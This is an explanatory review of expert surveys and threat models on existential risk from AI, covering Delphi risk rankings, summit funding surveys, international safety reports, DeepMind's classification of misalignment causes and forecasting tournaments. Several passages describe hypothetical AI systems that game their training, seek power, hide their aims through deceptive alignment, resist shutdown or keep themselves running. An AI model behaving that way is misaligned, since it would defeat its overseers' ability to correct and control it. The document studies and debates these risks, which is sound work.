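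Knowing a term is also different from knowing the idea behind it. Of Field's respondents, 63% were unfamiliar with "instrumental convergence", but 51% expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what the term describes. So at least 14% expected the drives without knowing much about the term. Many respondents were also unfamiliar with terms from their own field. For example, 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a type of statistical model.

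Field's survey included an experiment that could have helped separate cause from effect. Participants rated the statements, read one of four short passages assigned at random, and then rated the statements again. The passages were Russell's case for worrying about AI, a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, Bill Joy's warning about technology, mostly about technologies other than AI, and a magazine article on AI that did not mention existential risk. Participants became slightly more concerned on average, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and no passage clearly raised concern more than the others.

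This counts a little against the idea that unfamiliarity is the main cause of scepticism. But only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. A text that takes less than five minutes to read is also a poor substitute for knowing a body of research.

Kestin and Soares studied a longer presentation, given at a public Harvard University event in March 2026. Soares gave a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then discussed objections with Kestin and answered questions from the audience. In surveys before and after the event, 89 people estimated the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI companies continued largely unimpeded. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their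 estimates and two lowered them.

An hour of argument can evidently change newcomers' minds, at least for that evening. But before the event, people who knew little about AI risk gave similar estimates to people who knew a lot, which Field's explanation would not predict. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their typical estimate was already around 50%, so they probably included few sceptics of any kind. Some attendees may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was one of the study's two authors.

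Some of the written comments in Field's survey are hard to attribute to unfamiliarity. One respondent objected to predicting human-level intelligence by extrapolating trends in computing, and another denied that the current approach to AI would lead to general intelligence. A third thought the biggest misconception was that catastrophe would come from rogue AI, and instead expected it to come from slow damage to society, including fake news that undermines a shared view of the world, rising inequality, and more military confrontations caused by autonomous weapons.

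## How experts rank different kinds of AI risk

An expert who calls one AI risk greater than another may mean that it is more likely, that it would do more harm, or that it deserves more money and effort. The same expert can rank the risks differently on each measure.

Respondents to the AI Impacts survey could rank misinformation above or below misaligned AI, depending on whether they cared more about likelihood or severity. Risk managers often combine the two into expected harm, which is the probability multiplied by the size of the harm. Priority for resources depends instead on how much extra effort would achieve. An expert might think AI takeover has the highest expected harm but still prefer to spend the next million dollars on preventing AI-assisted fraud, if many researchers already work on takeover and a few cheap rules would stop most of the fraud.

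Two recent surveys measured different things, so a risk can rank high in one and low in the other without contradiction. In late 2025, a panel of 272 experts rated the probability and severity of 24 AI risks, but not how easily anyone could reduce them. Attendees at the 2026 summit on existential risk were instead asked which risks deserve more resources, and their survey had no question about how likely each risk is.

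### Twenty-four risks over five years

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method, showing experts the group's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. They came from 37 countries. About 45% of those who named their type of employer worked at universities, and 4% worked at leading AI companies.

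The 24 risks came from an existing classification of 1,725 risks described in earlier research. They range from toxic content and loss of privacy to misaligned AI and AI-assisted weapons. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number qualified to rate each risk varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that it might cause by late 2030. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or an intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the global collapse of democracy. Experts did this twice, first assuming that governments and organisations would take no new measures against AI risks, and then assuming that these bodies would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

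A catastrophe in this sense can be far smaller than an existential one, since an event that killed a million people would leave more than 99.9% of humanity alive. The financial threshold is lower still in one respect, because putting $100 billion on the same level as a million deaths values each death at $100,000. The researchers first set the threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. They acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent across kinds of harm.

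The average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if no new measures are taken. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, along with misaligned AI. "Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception, hacking, weapons design and self-replication, which could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident.

| Risk | Experts in this area | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance with pragmatic measures |
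|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | 125 | 3.44 or less | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive races | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

Ranking risks by their chance of causing a catastrophe gives a different order from ranking them by average severity. Experts give misaligned AI a higher chance of causing a catastrophe than false information, but not a higher average severity. This can happen when a risk is likely to do either very little harm or a great deal. For example, a risk with a 30% chance of reaching the fifth level, a catastrophe, and a 70% chance of reaching only the second has an average severity of 2.9. A risk certain to reach the fourth level has a higher average, 4, but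 no chance of causing a catastrophe.

The exact order is not very reliable. Three of the risks have the same average severity to two decimal places, and the gap between first and fifth place is 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The 95% confidence intervals for the chance of catastrophe are also wide, running from 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and from 8.9% to 18.1% for false information, so even these two intervals overlap.

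Different people rated different risks, which makes the risks harder to compare. If security specialists are more pessimistic than other experts, weapons and cyberattacks will rank higher for that reason alone. Saeri and colleagues also suspect that people may be especially worried about their own field, and that volunteers for a survey of AI risks may be more worried than other experts. Of the 826 people they invited directly or through colleagues, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Others nominated themselves on a public form or came through professional networks.

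Experts estimated that pragmatic measures would lower the chance of catastrophe by about 10 percentage points for dangerous capabilities and for competitive races, 9 for weapons and cyberattacks, and 8 for misaligned AI. These differences may not show where effort would do the most good, because the highest risks had the most room to fall, and experts may have imagined quite different measures from the survey's one-sentence description. The survey also had no questions about what any measure would cost or whether it would work. Saeri and colleagues note that a catastrophic risk nobody can reduce may call for a different response from a moderate risk that is easy to fix.

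### Why the 24 figures have no meaningful total

Saeri and colleagues warn against concluding from the 18 risks with at least a 10% chance each that the experts thought a catastrophe was very likely. They did not ask for the chance that at least one would happen. Adding the individual chances does not give that probability, since the total is at least 180%. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%, but Saeri and colleagues expect the outcomes to be correlated.

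Many of the categories also overlap. If AI helps terrorists make a biological weapon, the attack belongs under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". Other categories describe conditions that worsen other risks. One expert gave lack of transparency a low chance of causing harm because its serious consequences all belonged under other headings. Another described the risks from many AI systems interacting as mostly a catalyst for other risks.

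A single disaster could therefore count several times. For instance, a company racing its rivals might release a system that nobody understands well, and that system might turn out to be misaligned and use its hacking skills to shut down power grids across a continent. An expert could reasonably have counted this catastrophe under competitive races, lack of transparency, misaligned AI and dangerous capabilities.

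If the same people had rated every risk, the chance of at least one happening would be between 21.5%, the figure for the most likely risk, and 100%, depending on how much the scenarios overlap. To narrow that range, the researchers would have had to ask each expert for the chance of any AI catastrophe by 2030. The answers still would not have been comparable with most P(doom) figures, which use a much higher threshold for catastrophe. Forecasting tournaments that used a stricter definition, such as the deaths of 800 million people, produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030.

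### Different stories under one heading

Saeri and colleagues add that experts who rated the same risk may have imagined different routes to the same level of harm. The experts' written comments on misaligned AI suggest this happened.

One expert considered a coding agent that deletes part of a company's database while carrying out a task, the same mistake made with airline passenger records, and an AI system that runs laboratory experiments and accidentally creates a lethal virus. Another extrapolated from tests of AI abilities and expected that by 2030 systems would be able to do software tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours. This expert thought a misaligned system with those skills could mount a long cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

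A third expert thought a single superintelligence was less likely in the next five years than a growing number of narrow systems, each pursuing a goal such as higher profits or more engaged users. Such systems could do many kinds of smaller damage, so this expert considered extreme outcomes less likely. A fourth doubted that current AI tools could form their own goals.

The average of about 17% for misaligned AI combines all of these views, so, like an overall P(doom), it provides almost no information about which scenarios the experts believed.

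### How far the panel disagreed

The study's supplements give confidence intervals for the average answers but not the spread of individual answers. The intervals allow a rough estimate of that spread. A 95% confidence interval for an average extends about 1.96 × SD/√n on either side, where n is the number of people and SD is the standard deviation, a measure of spread that gives extra weight to extreme answers.

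For dangerous capabilities, the interval extends 4.75 points on either side. If all 120 experts in this area answered, the standard deviation was about 4.75 × √120/1.96, or 27 points. The same calculation gives 29 points for weapons and cyberattacks. If a fifth of the experts did not answer, the standard deviations would be about 24 and 26 points.

These spreads are very large for averages of about 21%. Answers cannot go below zero, so many experts probably gave low figures and a minority gave much higher ones. For example, if three quarters of a group answered 5% and the rest answered 70%, the average would be 21% and the standard deviation 28 points, although nobody answered close to 21%.

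Saeri and colleagues confirm that experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe was, even after three rounds. They disagreed more about risks with few historical precedents, such as misaligned AI, dangerous capabilities and centralisation of power. People who disagree about cybercrime can consult records of past incidents, but there are no past cases of AI takeover to draw on.

The panel also disagreed about which risks mattered most. Each of the 272 experts could choose up to three risks from the full list that concerned them most over the next five years. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, but only 26.8% of experts chose it. Next were centralisation of power (23.5%), large-scale disinformation and influence (22.1%), and two risks tied at 21.6%: dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality. If everyone had chosen three at random, each risk would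 have received 12.5%, so experts chose the most popular one only about twice as often as chance would predict. No scenario clearly stood out among the researchers surveyed in 2020 either, though they were dividing probability among scenarios for an existential catastrophe rather than choosing the risks that concerned them most.

The experts' ranking of risks by concern did not always match the ranking by severity. Overreliance on AI, for example, ranked eighth by concern but twentieth by severity. One possible reason is that the experts could choose risks outside their own field, where the most publicised dangers may come to mind first. They may also have cared about harms that the severity scale did not capture.

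Experts agreed much more about who should act. For nearly all 24 risks, the median expert considered developers of general-purpose AI highly or primarily responsible for addressing the risk, and ratings for governments, regulators and standards bodies were similarly high for most risks. People who worry about different risks may therefore still want the same companies and public bodies to act.

### What the summit attendees wanted to fund

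The second survey went to attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field. In February 2026, before the summit, the organisers asked them about existential risk, the arrival of AGI, and how the field should use its resources. The organisers published the answers of the 59 people who agreed to share them.

The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Nine people (15%) answered 70% or more.

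The question did not mention AI, so the answers are not quite estimates of P(doom). One respondent thought most of the risk came from the wider effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Some of the range in answers reflects different readings of the question, since respondents disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One did not count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no present-day humans were left. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but thought such a future might not be bad.

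The organisers then asked whether, "on the current margin", people working on existential risk should direct more or fewer resources to various problems. They scored answers from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). The highest average reported was +0.78, for AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize lasting power, for example by creating a permanent authoritarian state. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more or much more work on it. Efforts to improve the long-term future, beyond ensuring that humanity survives, averaged +0.51, and misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14.

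The last result is surprising for a group so worried about existential risk, but it is small. The average was −0.14 among 59 people, so it would have been zero if eight of them had each chosen the next answer up. It also came almost entirely from respondents who expected AGI later, who leaned clearly towards spending less on misaligned takeover. Those who expected at least an even chance of AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more. AGI here meant AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people.

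The survey did not establish why. People who expect AGI soon may fear that alignment research will not be ready, while the others may think there is time to solve the problem or to fund it later. Or the groups may disagree about current progress. In memos for the summit, some attendees argued that alignment was going fairly well and that developers had greatly reduced some worrying behaviour, while others thought current models were already misaligned in ways that would be extremely dangerous in more capable systems. People who expected AGI sooner were probably not much more worried overall than the others. They tended to give higher estimates of existential risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation.

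Respondents' comments show that several considerations other than probability and severity affected their answers. One found all the problems extremely important and rated them mainly by how neglected they were. Another wanted less work on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably deal with it, and more on authoritarian takeover because those agencies might cause it. A third favoured work on human takeover partly because politicians and the public might understand it more easily. None of these reasons implies that misaligned takeover is unlikely.

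### Objections to the summit survey

One critic thought the results came from an "echo chamber". The critic said the organisers invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, gave them memos by prominent members of the group, polled them, and then presented the results as the views of leaders in AI safety. Several widely read memos argued for giving more attention to AI-enabled human takeover, the problem that ranked first. The critic estimated that the invitees represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

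An organiser agreed that some talks and popular memos emphasised human takeover, and that some people had read the memos before answering, but thought this had influenced the answers less than the critic suggested. The organisers had soon started ranking memos by attendees' votes, and some of the memos they had first highlighted received fewer votes than others. Many attendees had probably thought about these questions before, and many had probably answered before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda. Comparing answers given before and after the memos became available would help to show how large the influence was.

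The organiser replied that it was fair for an event about existential risk to invite people who worked on it. Another commenter objected that several groups who care about existential risk think quite differently from one another, such as MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine-learning researchers, and people at Anthropic. An attendee estimated that two or three of the five groups on the commenter's list were reasonably well represented.

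Another criticism was that people who think AGI is far away rarely become leaders in AI safety, while those mainly concerned about AI's present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend. Who attended could therefore have affected both the risk estimates and the expected dates for AGI. The organisers had noted that the sample was self-selected.

A separate problem was that the word "marginal" was ambiguous. Respondents who imagine the field growing can ask for more work on everything, but those who imagine a fixed budget have to take money from one problem to fund another, and may take it from misaligned AI because that already receives a lot. The critic suspected that the answers mixed both interpretations, which would make the negative average for misaligned takeover much less surprising. The organiser's reply did not address this. Asking people to divide a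 fixed sum among the problems would remove the ambiguity, and asking them separately how likely each one is would show whether those who wanted to cut a budget also thought the danger was small.

### How official reports describe the disagreement

International reports on AI safety describe expert disagreement in words instead of percentages, and focus on "loss of control". The term covers situations where AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. This includes both AI systems actively undermining control and people gradually giving it up, so the term spans several of the scenarios researchers have proposed.

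More than 100 participants at a 2025 conference in Singapore contributed to a joint statement of research priorities. *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) describes a "lack of expert consensus" on how likely loss of control is. It quotes that year's International AI Safety Report on expert opinion about the next several years. Some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and some gave it a modest likelihood but thought it deserved attention because it could be so severe.

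The third position is about priority as well as probability, so someone who gives loss of control a 3% chance and someone who gives it 15% could both hold it. People in the second and third groups might also support the same precautions, even if they disagree about how likely those precautions are to be needed. Tegmark and colleagues treated the range of opinion as a reason to develop better ways to assess the risk.

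Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) again say in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly. Some experts find it implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention given its potential severity. The report gives no figures for this range, so readers cannot tell whether estimates run from 1% to 10% or from 5% to 95%.

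According to the report by Bengio and colleagues, the risk of losing control of AI systems depends on whether the systems have the abilities needed to undermine control, whether they tend to use them that way, and whether people deploy them with enough access and permissions to do serious harm. Two experts could therefore give the same low estimate for different reasons, because one doubts the systems will be capable enough and the other expects companies to restrict them. Bengio and colleagues list the lack of detailed threat modelling among the main gaps in the evidence.

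In February 2026, they judged that AI agents could not yet work independently for long enough to cause a loss of control. By July, Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, were describing agents that earned money through cryptocurrency transfers to keep themselves running. They reported credible fears among scientists that some AI systems might soon spread through the internet like an invasive species, but still considered current abilities insufficient for a full loss of control.

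The section on loss of control in the 2026 Singapore document no longer includes the sentence about a lack of expert consensus. This does not show that experts now agree, because the consensus in the document's title is about research priorities. Casper and Mindermann instead call assessing this risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". They emphasise how varied the scenarios are, since one system or many could be responsible, and control could be lost by accident, on purpose or through a gradual increase in AI's influence over the economy and government. They recommend more threat modelling to learn how likely and how close these scenarios are.

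Tests of AI systems have not settled the matter either. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review published in October 2026, examines whether existing tests measure what they are supposed to measure and whether their results apply outside the laboratory. It rates the plausibility of loss of control as weak on this evidence because the tests are immature, not because it found the risk to be low. An expert who expects misaligned AI on theoretical grounds and one who wants to see it demonstrated first could both accept that rating without changing their estimates.

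## Agreement on causes among researchers who prefer different scenarios

The 2020 survey listed "Superintelligence" and Christiano's influence-seeking scenario as separate options, but two researchers who disagree about which is more likely may both think that developers will train systems that end up with goals nobody intended.

In *Clarifying AI X-risk* (2022), Kenton, Shah and colleagues on DeepMind's AGI safety team reviewed the most popular threat models for misaligned AI to see how much they had in common. They sorted the models by the technical cause of the misalignment and by how it leads to catastrophe. They concluded that alignment researchers may agree more than their disagreements suggest.

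### Two causes and two paths

One technical cause is specification gaming, in which training rewards the wrong behaviour. Suppose people rate a chatbot's answers to medical questions and prefer confident answers, including wrong ones they cannot check. Their ratings then train the chatbot to sound convincing whether or not it is right.

The other cause is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal in situations unlike its training. Suppose developers train a delivery robot in a town where customers, and nobody else, have red front doors. They reward it only when a parcel reaches the right customer, so the feedback is always correct. In the next town the robot still avoids traffic and climbs stairs, but it takes every parcel to the nearest red door. If it had broken down instead, that would not count as goal misgeneralisation.

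Both causes can operate in the same system. To tell them apart, Kenton and colleagues call feedback good if it rewards exactly the outputs that a competent, well-motivated AI would choose. The system's reasons don't matter, so rewarding right answers counts as good feedback even if the system gives them only to hide its bad intentions. They acknowledge that under this definition, a single bad rating among a huge number makes a failure count as specification gaming, even if that rating made no difference.

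On one of the two paths to catastrophe, a misaligned system seeks power because power helps it achieve its goal. For example, a system whose only goal is to raise a company's profits might gather money and computing resources, win influence over regulators, and prevent anyone from switching it off.

On the other path, the danger comes from complicated interactions between systems that people depend on and cannot easily stop or replace. Christiano's city, where automated policing improves the crime figures by hiding crimes, could be part of such a failure even if no system in it plans a takeover. Kenton and colleagues expect many AI systems in any realistic scenario, so having many systems is not enough to put a scenario on this path. They say they did not analyse this path in much depth.

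The review covered writers including Christiano, Cotra, Ngo, Shah, Nate Soares of MIRI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and Michael Cohen and colleagues.

| Path to catastrophe | Specification gaming | Both causes | Goal misgeneralisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned system seeks power | Cohen and colleagues | Carlsmith, Christiano (influence-seeking), Cotra, Ngo, Shah | Soares |
| Many systems interact | Christiano (easily measured goals) | None found | None found |

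Kenton and colleagues place five threat models in the same category, although the models describe different events. In Christiano's, for example, influence-seekers spread through the economy until a crisis, while in Shah's, a system goes wrong after the world changes. Kenton and colleagues add that all five would still hold if one of the two causes were absent.

Sorting scenarios this way would remove some of the disagreement in the 2020 survey. If one respondent gave 30% to "Superintelligence" and 5% to the influence-seeking scenario, and another gave the reverse, both gave a total of 35% to a misaligned system seeking power.

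But the reviewers' choice of material made agreement more likely. They looked for threat models in which the risk comes mainly from technical causes rather than people's poor decisions about how to use AI, so they left out war and misuse. The median respondent in 2020 gave the three misalignment scenarios a total of 50%, so even complete agreement about the technical causes would cover only about half of what those researchers were worried about. Shah, one of the reviewers, also wrote one of the five similar threat models.

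### The team's consensus model

The DeepMind researchers then looked for a threat model they could all find plausible. They asked which one would most likely be responsible if misaligned AI had caused an existential catastrophe, so their answer doesn't depend on how likely such a catastrophe is. Even the most likely threat model need not have a high chance of being the cause. If there are ten candidates, its chance might be only 25%.

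In the team's model, developers build AGI by scaling up foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on broad data. They then fine-tune these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model further using people's judgments of its outputs. They need few other fundamental innovations.

This produces what the team calls a misaligned consequentialist, a system that picks the plan with the best outcome by a measure its designers did not intend. Goal misgeneralisation contributes slightly more to the risk than specification gaming does. The system seeks power and hides its aims by behaving well (deceptive alignment). Developers do not catch it, partly because interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, is hard. Important people also fail to understand the danger, so society responds too weakly to early warnings.

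The team marked which points its members agreed on and which ones drew somewhat varied opinions. It also worded three points as mere possibilities:

- The misaligned consequentialist may arise mainly during RLHF, because the tasks developers use it for benefit more from planning than the prediction of text does.
- Giving the system certain components, such as a scratchpad for memory and planning, may speed the process up.
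- It may be unclear who actually controls AI development.

The model explains how developers might come to build something like a utility maximiser, which Shah had pointed out was missing from the older argument about such systems. The team kept the model fairly general because extra detail could distract readers and would be more likely to be wrong. The closest published threat model is Cotra's.

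A consensus among colleagues who discussed the question together is weaker evidence than the same answer from people who had never met. However, Victoria Krakovna, a member of the team, wrote in a later review of the post that she still endorsed both the classification and the consensus model. She was mainly unsure whether large language models would become goal-directed enough for deceptive alignment, and how likely deceptive alignment was compared with other ways AI could become dangerous.

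Krakovna also considered how to classify a newer threat model from Soares, which she summarised as the idea that honesty is hard to separate from general ability. She would probably put it under specification gaming, but thought it could also be goal misgeneralisation. Because a member of the team could place the same threat model under either cause, the number of authors in each column of the table should not carry much weight.

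### Rating the arguments separately

Eight members of the same team also rated individual arguments instead of whole threat models. They rated the 43 arguments in Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (June 2022) for why AGI would probably kill everyone. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (Krakovna, 2022) gives the results and comments without names. By Krakovna's count, DeepMind then had the equivalent of 20 to 25 full-time staff working on alignment, so the eight were a minority.

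Krakovna listed nine arguments as drawing the most agreement, four as drawing the most disagreement, and 16 as the most controversial within the team. The other 14 are on none of these lists.

| Part of Yudkowsky's list | Arguments | Most agreement | Most disagreement | Most controversial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic challenges | 9 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| The leap from safe to dangerous conditions | 6 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
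| Giving AI the intended goals | 9 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Interpretability | 9 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Other safety schemes | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Society's failure to cope | 7 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 43 | 9 | 4 | 16 |

The nine most accepted arguments fit the consensus model well and are mainly about what advanced AI would be like. They include the claims that AI will not stop at human ability, that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over, and that training a system on a precise objective doesn't make it pursue that objective internally.

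Arguments about how people can respond were less widely accepted. None of the seven arguments about society's failure to cope was among the most accepted. The team was divided over whether the world could cooperate to avoid building AGI and whether narrow AI systems could help enough to make a difference.

The team particularly disliked Yudkowsky's argument that someone must use AI to perform a "pivotal act", a powerful action that stops anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. Most members agreed that the period of acute danger has to end somehow, but doubted that a small group would have to end it with one dramatic action. Some preferred regulation or using AI to help people cooperate.

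The ratings also make the team look more united than it was. According to Krakovna, people often agreed with an argument as stated but disagreed about how much it added to the risk. For example, one member mostly agreed that people cannot make a powerful AI safe just by discovering that a weaker one is planning to kill them, but thought such a discovery would transform the debate about AI safety among researchers, companies and the wider world. Another accepted that a system that plans purely by outcomes will naturally resist correction, but rejected what they took to be Yudkowsky's view that all systems tend to become like that.

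Krakovna thought it would have been better to collect two ratings for each argument, one for whether it was true and one for whether its implications for risk were true. In a later review, she said she had not repeated the survey but expected the ratings to be about the same or to have moved somewhat towards disagreement. She had become more optimistic about international cooperation, and found the best language models at the time surprisingly far from being consequentialists for their capabilities.

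### Seventeen interviews

The DeepMind researchers worked in one organisation and knew one another's views. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with a more varied group of 17 AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe and, if so, how this was most likely to happen.

| Failure or source of risk | Number of interviewees |
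|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI | 7 accepted this to some degree, 2 rejected it |
| Carelessness by companies developing AI | 4 |
| A complicated chain of events that no simple story captures | 4 |
| Misuse of open-source models, as the main concern | 1 |
| AIs that run the economy and push people aside | 1 |
| Extreme inequality that becomes permanent | 1 |
| A collapse of trust in institutions | 1 |

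These counts are minimums because not every topic came up in every interview. One person could also appear in several rows. For example, those who emphasised carelessness were explaining how extinction could happen, and their answer is compatible with a takeover.

Takeover by misaligned AI was the most common scenario, but some interviewees had different fears. Gillian Hadfield worried that people would build AI into banking and law before it could reliably follow society's rules. People might then stop trusting those institutions and withdraw from them, as in a bank run, and the economy might never recover. Nora Belrose gave about a 5% chance to permanent, extreme inequality and only about 1% to an AI takeover.

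Even those who discussed takeover had different causes in mind. Alex Turner thought AI might take over because a human told it to, but not because it had misunderstood its instructions, since language models had turned out to be good at grasping what people mean. Jamie Bernardi suggested that if AI does seek power, it may be because it learned to from humans, not because power is useful for almost any goal. David Krueger thought humanity's inability to coordinate would eventually produce something like the traditional out-of-control superintelligence.

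Some of these experts attributed a similar outcome to different causes, whereas the DeepMind team found a common cause behind different scenarios. Nine of the 17 also thought the field had relied too heavily on abstract theory, particularly the arguments of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Nobody from MIRI was available for an interview, so the people most likely to defend those arguments were missing. The interviewer also approached only people who already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, so a broader group would probably have disagreed more.

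### How much the shared explanation settles

Most scenarios about misaligned AI can be read as variants of a single argument. Training gives a system an unintended goal, power helps it achieve that goal, and people fail to stop it. On this reading, it matters less whether this takes a week or twenty years, or whether it involves one system or thousands. The five threat models in the same cell of DeepMind's table support this interpretation.

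Agreement on causes is also useful in practice, because a remedy for a shared cause helps in many scenarios. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out DeepMind's plan for making AGI safe, which includes several measures that don't require deciding exactly how a takeover would unfold. The company would develop better ways to judge a system's outputs and research which tasks need this oversight. Better judgments should reduce specification gaming, and choosing the right tasks should reduce goal misgeneralisation. As a second line of defence, DeepMind would monitor its own systems and restrict their access, as if each were an employee it could not trust.

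The shared argument may, however, be too abstract to settle much. It leaves out, for example, where a system runs and how many people use it. Ngo points out that a misaligned system on a lone server in the Bahamas is a very different threat from one that runs on an AI company's own servers and has a million users. Both could have acquired their goals in the same way, but monitoring inside the company might catch the second and would do nothing about the first.

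The argument also leaves open how hard the problem is. Kenton and colleagues say that researchers still disagree about how hard alignment is and what would count as a solution, and a person's views on these questions largely determine their overall probability of catastrophe. When another writer sorted research groups by how hard they thought alignment was, Krakovna put DeepMind's alignment researchers in the "fairly hard" category, which covered a P(doom) of 10% to 50%. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, she later estimated around a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction within 15 years. Her central threat model was still misaligned power-seeking.

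Shah's recent views are the clearest evidence that people with the same threat model can differ in how concerned they are. His threat model is in the same cell as Cotra's and Carlsmith's. But in December 2025, when he was head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, he told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that no argument he had seen, including theirs, showed that catastrophic misalignment would happen by default. He thought it was plausible enough to justify a lot of work but probably wouldn't happen. He was speaking for himself, not the company.

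Shah accepted that developers could easily, and might be likely to, accidentally train AI systems to deceive people. But he argued that developers might train systems on tasks lasting a week or perhaps a month, not a year, so the natural prediction is that a system will learn to cheat for a high score within that time. Taking over the world would make sense only for a system with much longer-term ambitions. Short-term cheating might develop into such ambitions, but he saw no reason to expect this by default.

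In the 2022 review's terms, Shah expects some specification gaming but doubts that it will lead to a system that seeks power over the whole world. Someone could agree with him about everything before that step, think the step itself is likely, and so have a far higher P(doom).

Shah was also unimpressed by most experiments in which current models appear to scheme. He thought that the model might be playing an evil AI from science fiction in some of them, and that in others it was protecting arguably good values, such as a reluctance to help with harmful requests. But he did not find the good behaviour of current models very reassuring either, because he had originally worried about systems too capable for people to supervise, and current models were not capable enough to test whether safety methods would work on such systems. He expected researchers to see many of the problems early and make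 progress on them, although their methods would still have to work on the first systems powerful enough to take over.

That optimism depends partly on steady progress. In 2022, the team disagreed about whether AI capabilities would increase smoothly. Shah and Irpan's 2025 plan assumes they will, at least relative to the computing power and research effort developers put in. Progress could still be extremely fast in calendar time if AI takes over much of the research.

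The plan, which five of the review's eight authors helped write, also leaves out most of the review's second path to catastrophe, through the interaction of many systems. It divides AI risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Structural risks arise when many people, organisations or AI systems interact and no single one is at fault, which largely describes Christiano's story about easily measured goals. Shah and Irpan's team set these risks aside because they are harder for an AI developer to address and often require new norms or institutions. This is a reasonable division of labour for a company, but it means the agreement about causes is still mostly about systems that seek power.

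Some people who find the existing arguments inconclusive are less hopeful than Shah. In June 2026, the researcher behind a new nonprofit called Resolution told Tom Reed that the leading companies' broadly similar plans for controlling superintelligence could work, but that nobody had a strong argument that they would. He expected a crucial change as models moved beyond human intelligence. Shah might accept much of this, since he also thinks that success with current models is little evidence about superhuman ones. Without a strong argument for either disaster or safety, a person's estimate depends heavily on which they expect by default.

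## Forecasting studies of what would change people's minds

When two people give very different probabilities of an AI catastrophe, one way to locate the disagreement is to ask each of them what would change their estimate. A question whose answer would change it is called a crux. The Forecasting Research Institute began looking for the sources of such disagreements in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and gave experts and superforecasters incentives to share persuasive arguments. The median probability of human extinction caused by AI was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. For an AI catastrophe that might fall short of extinction, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Experts were also more worried than superforecasters about nuclear weapons and biological risks, but the gap was widest for AI, and neither group persuaded the other much.

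Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly encountered the arguments for AI risk, and that many of the experts couldn't present them well. The institute designed its next study partly to test this.

### Eleven concerned people and eleven sceptics

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration run in April and May 2023, in which people who disagreed worked together to find evidence that would bring them closer. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasons well. The 11 "concerned" participants, whom the organisers expected to put the risk above 10%, were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and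 members of the wider effective altruism community recommended most of the concerned group.

The large gap between the groups was therefore a condition of the study, and the medians say nothing about how common either view is.

Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered only extinction or a collapse that kept either the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. A future in which AI systems take control but billions of people survive would not count.

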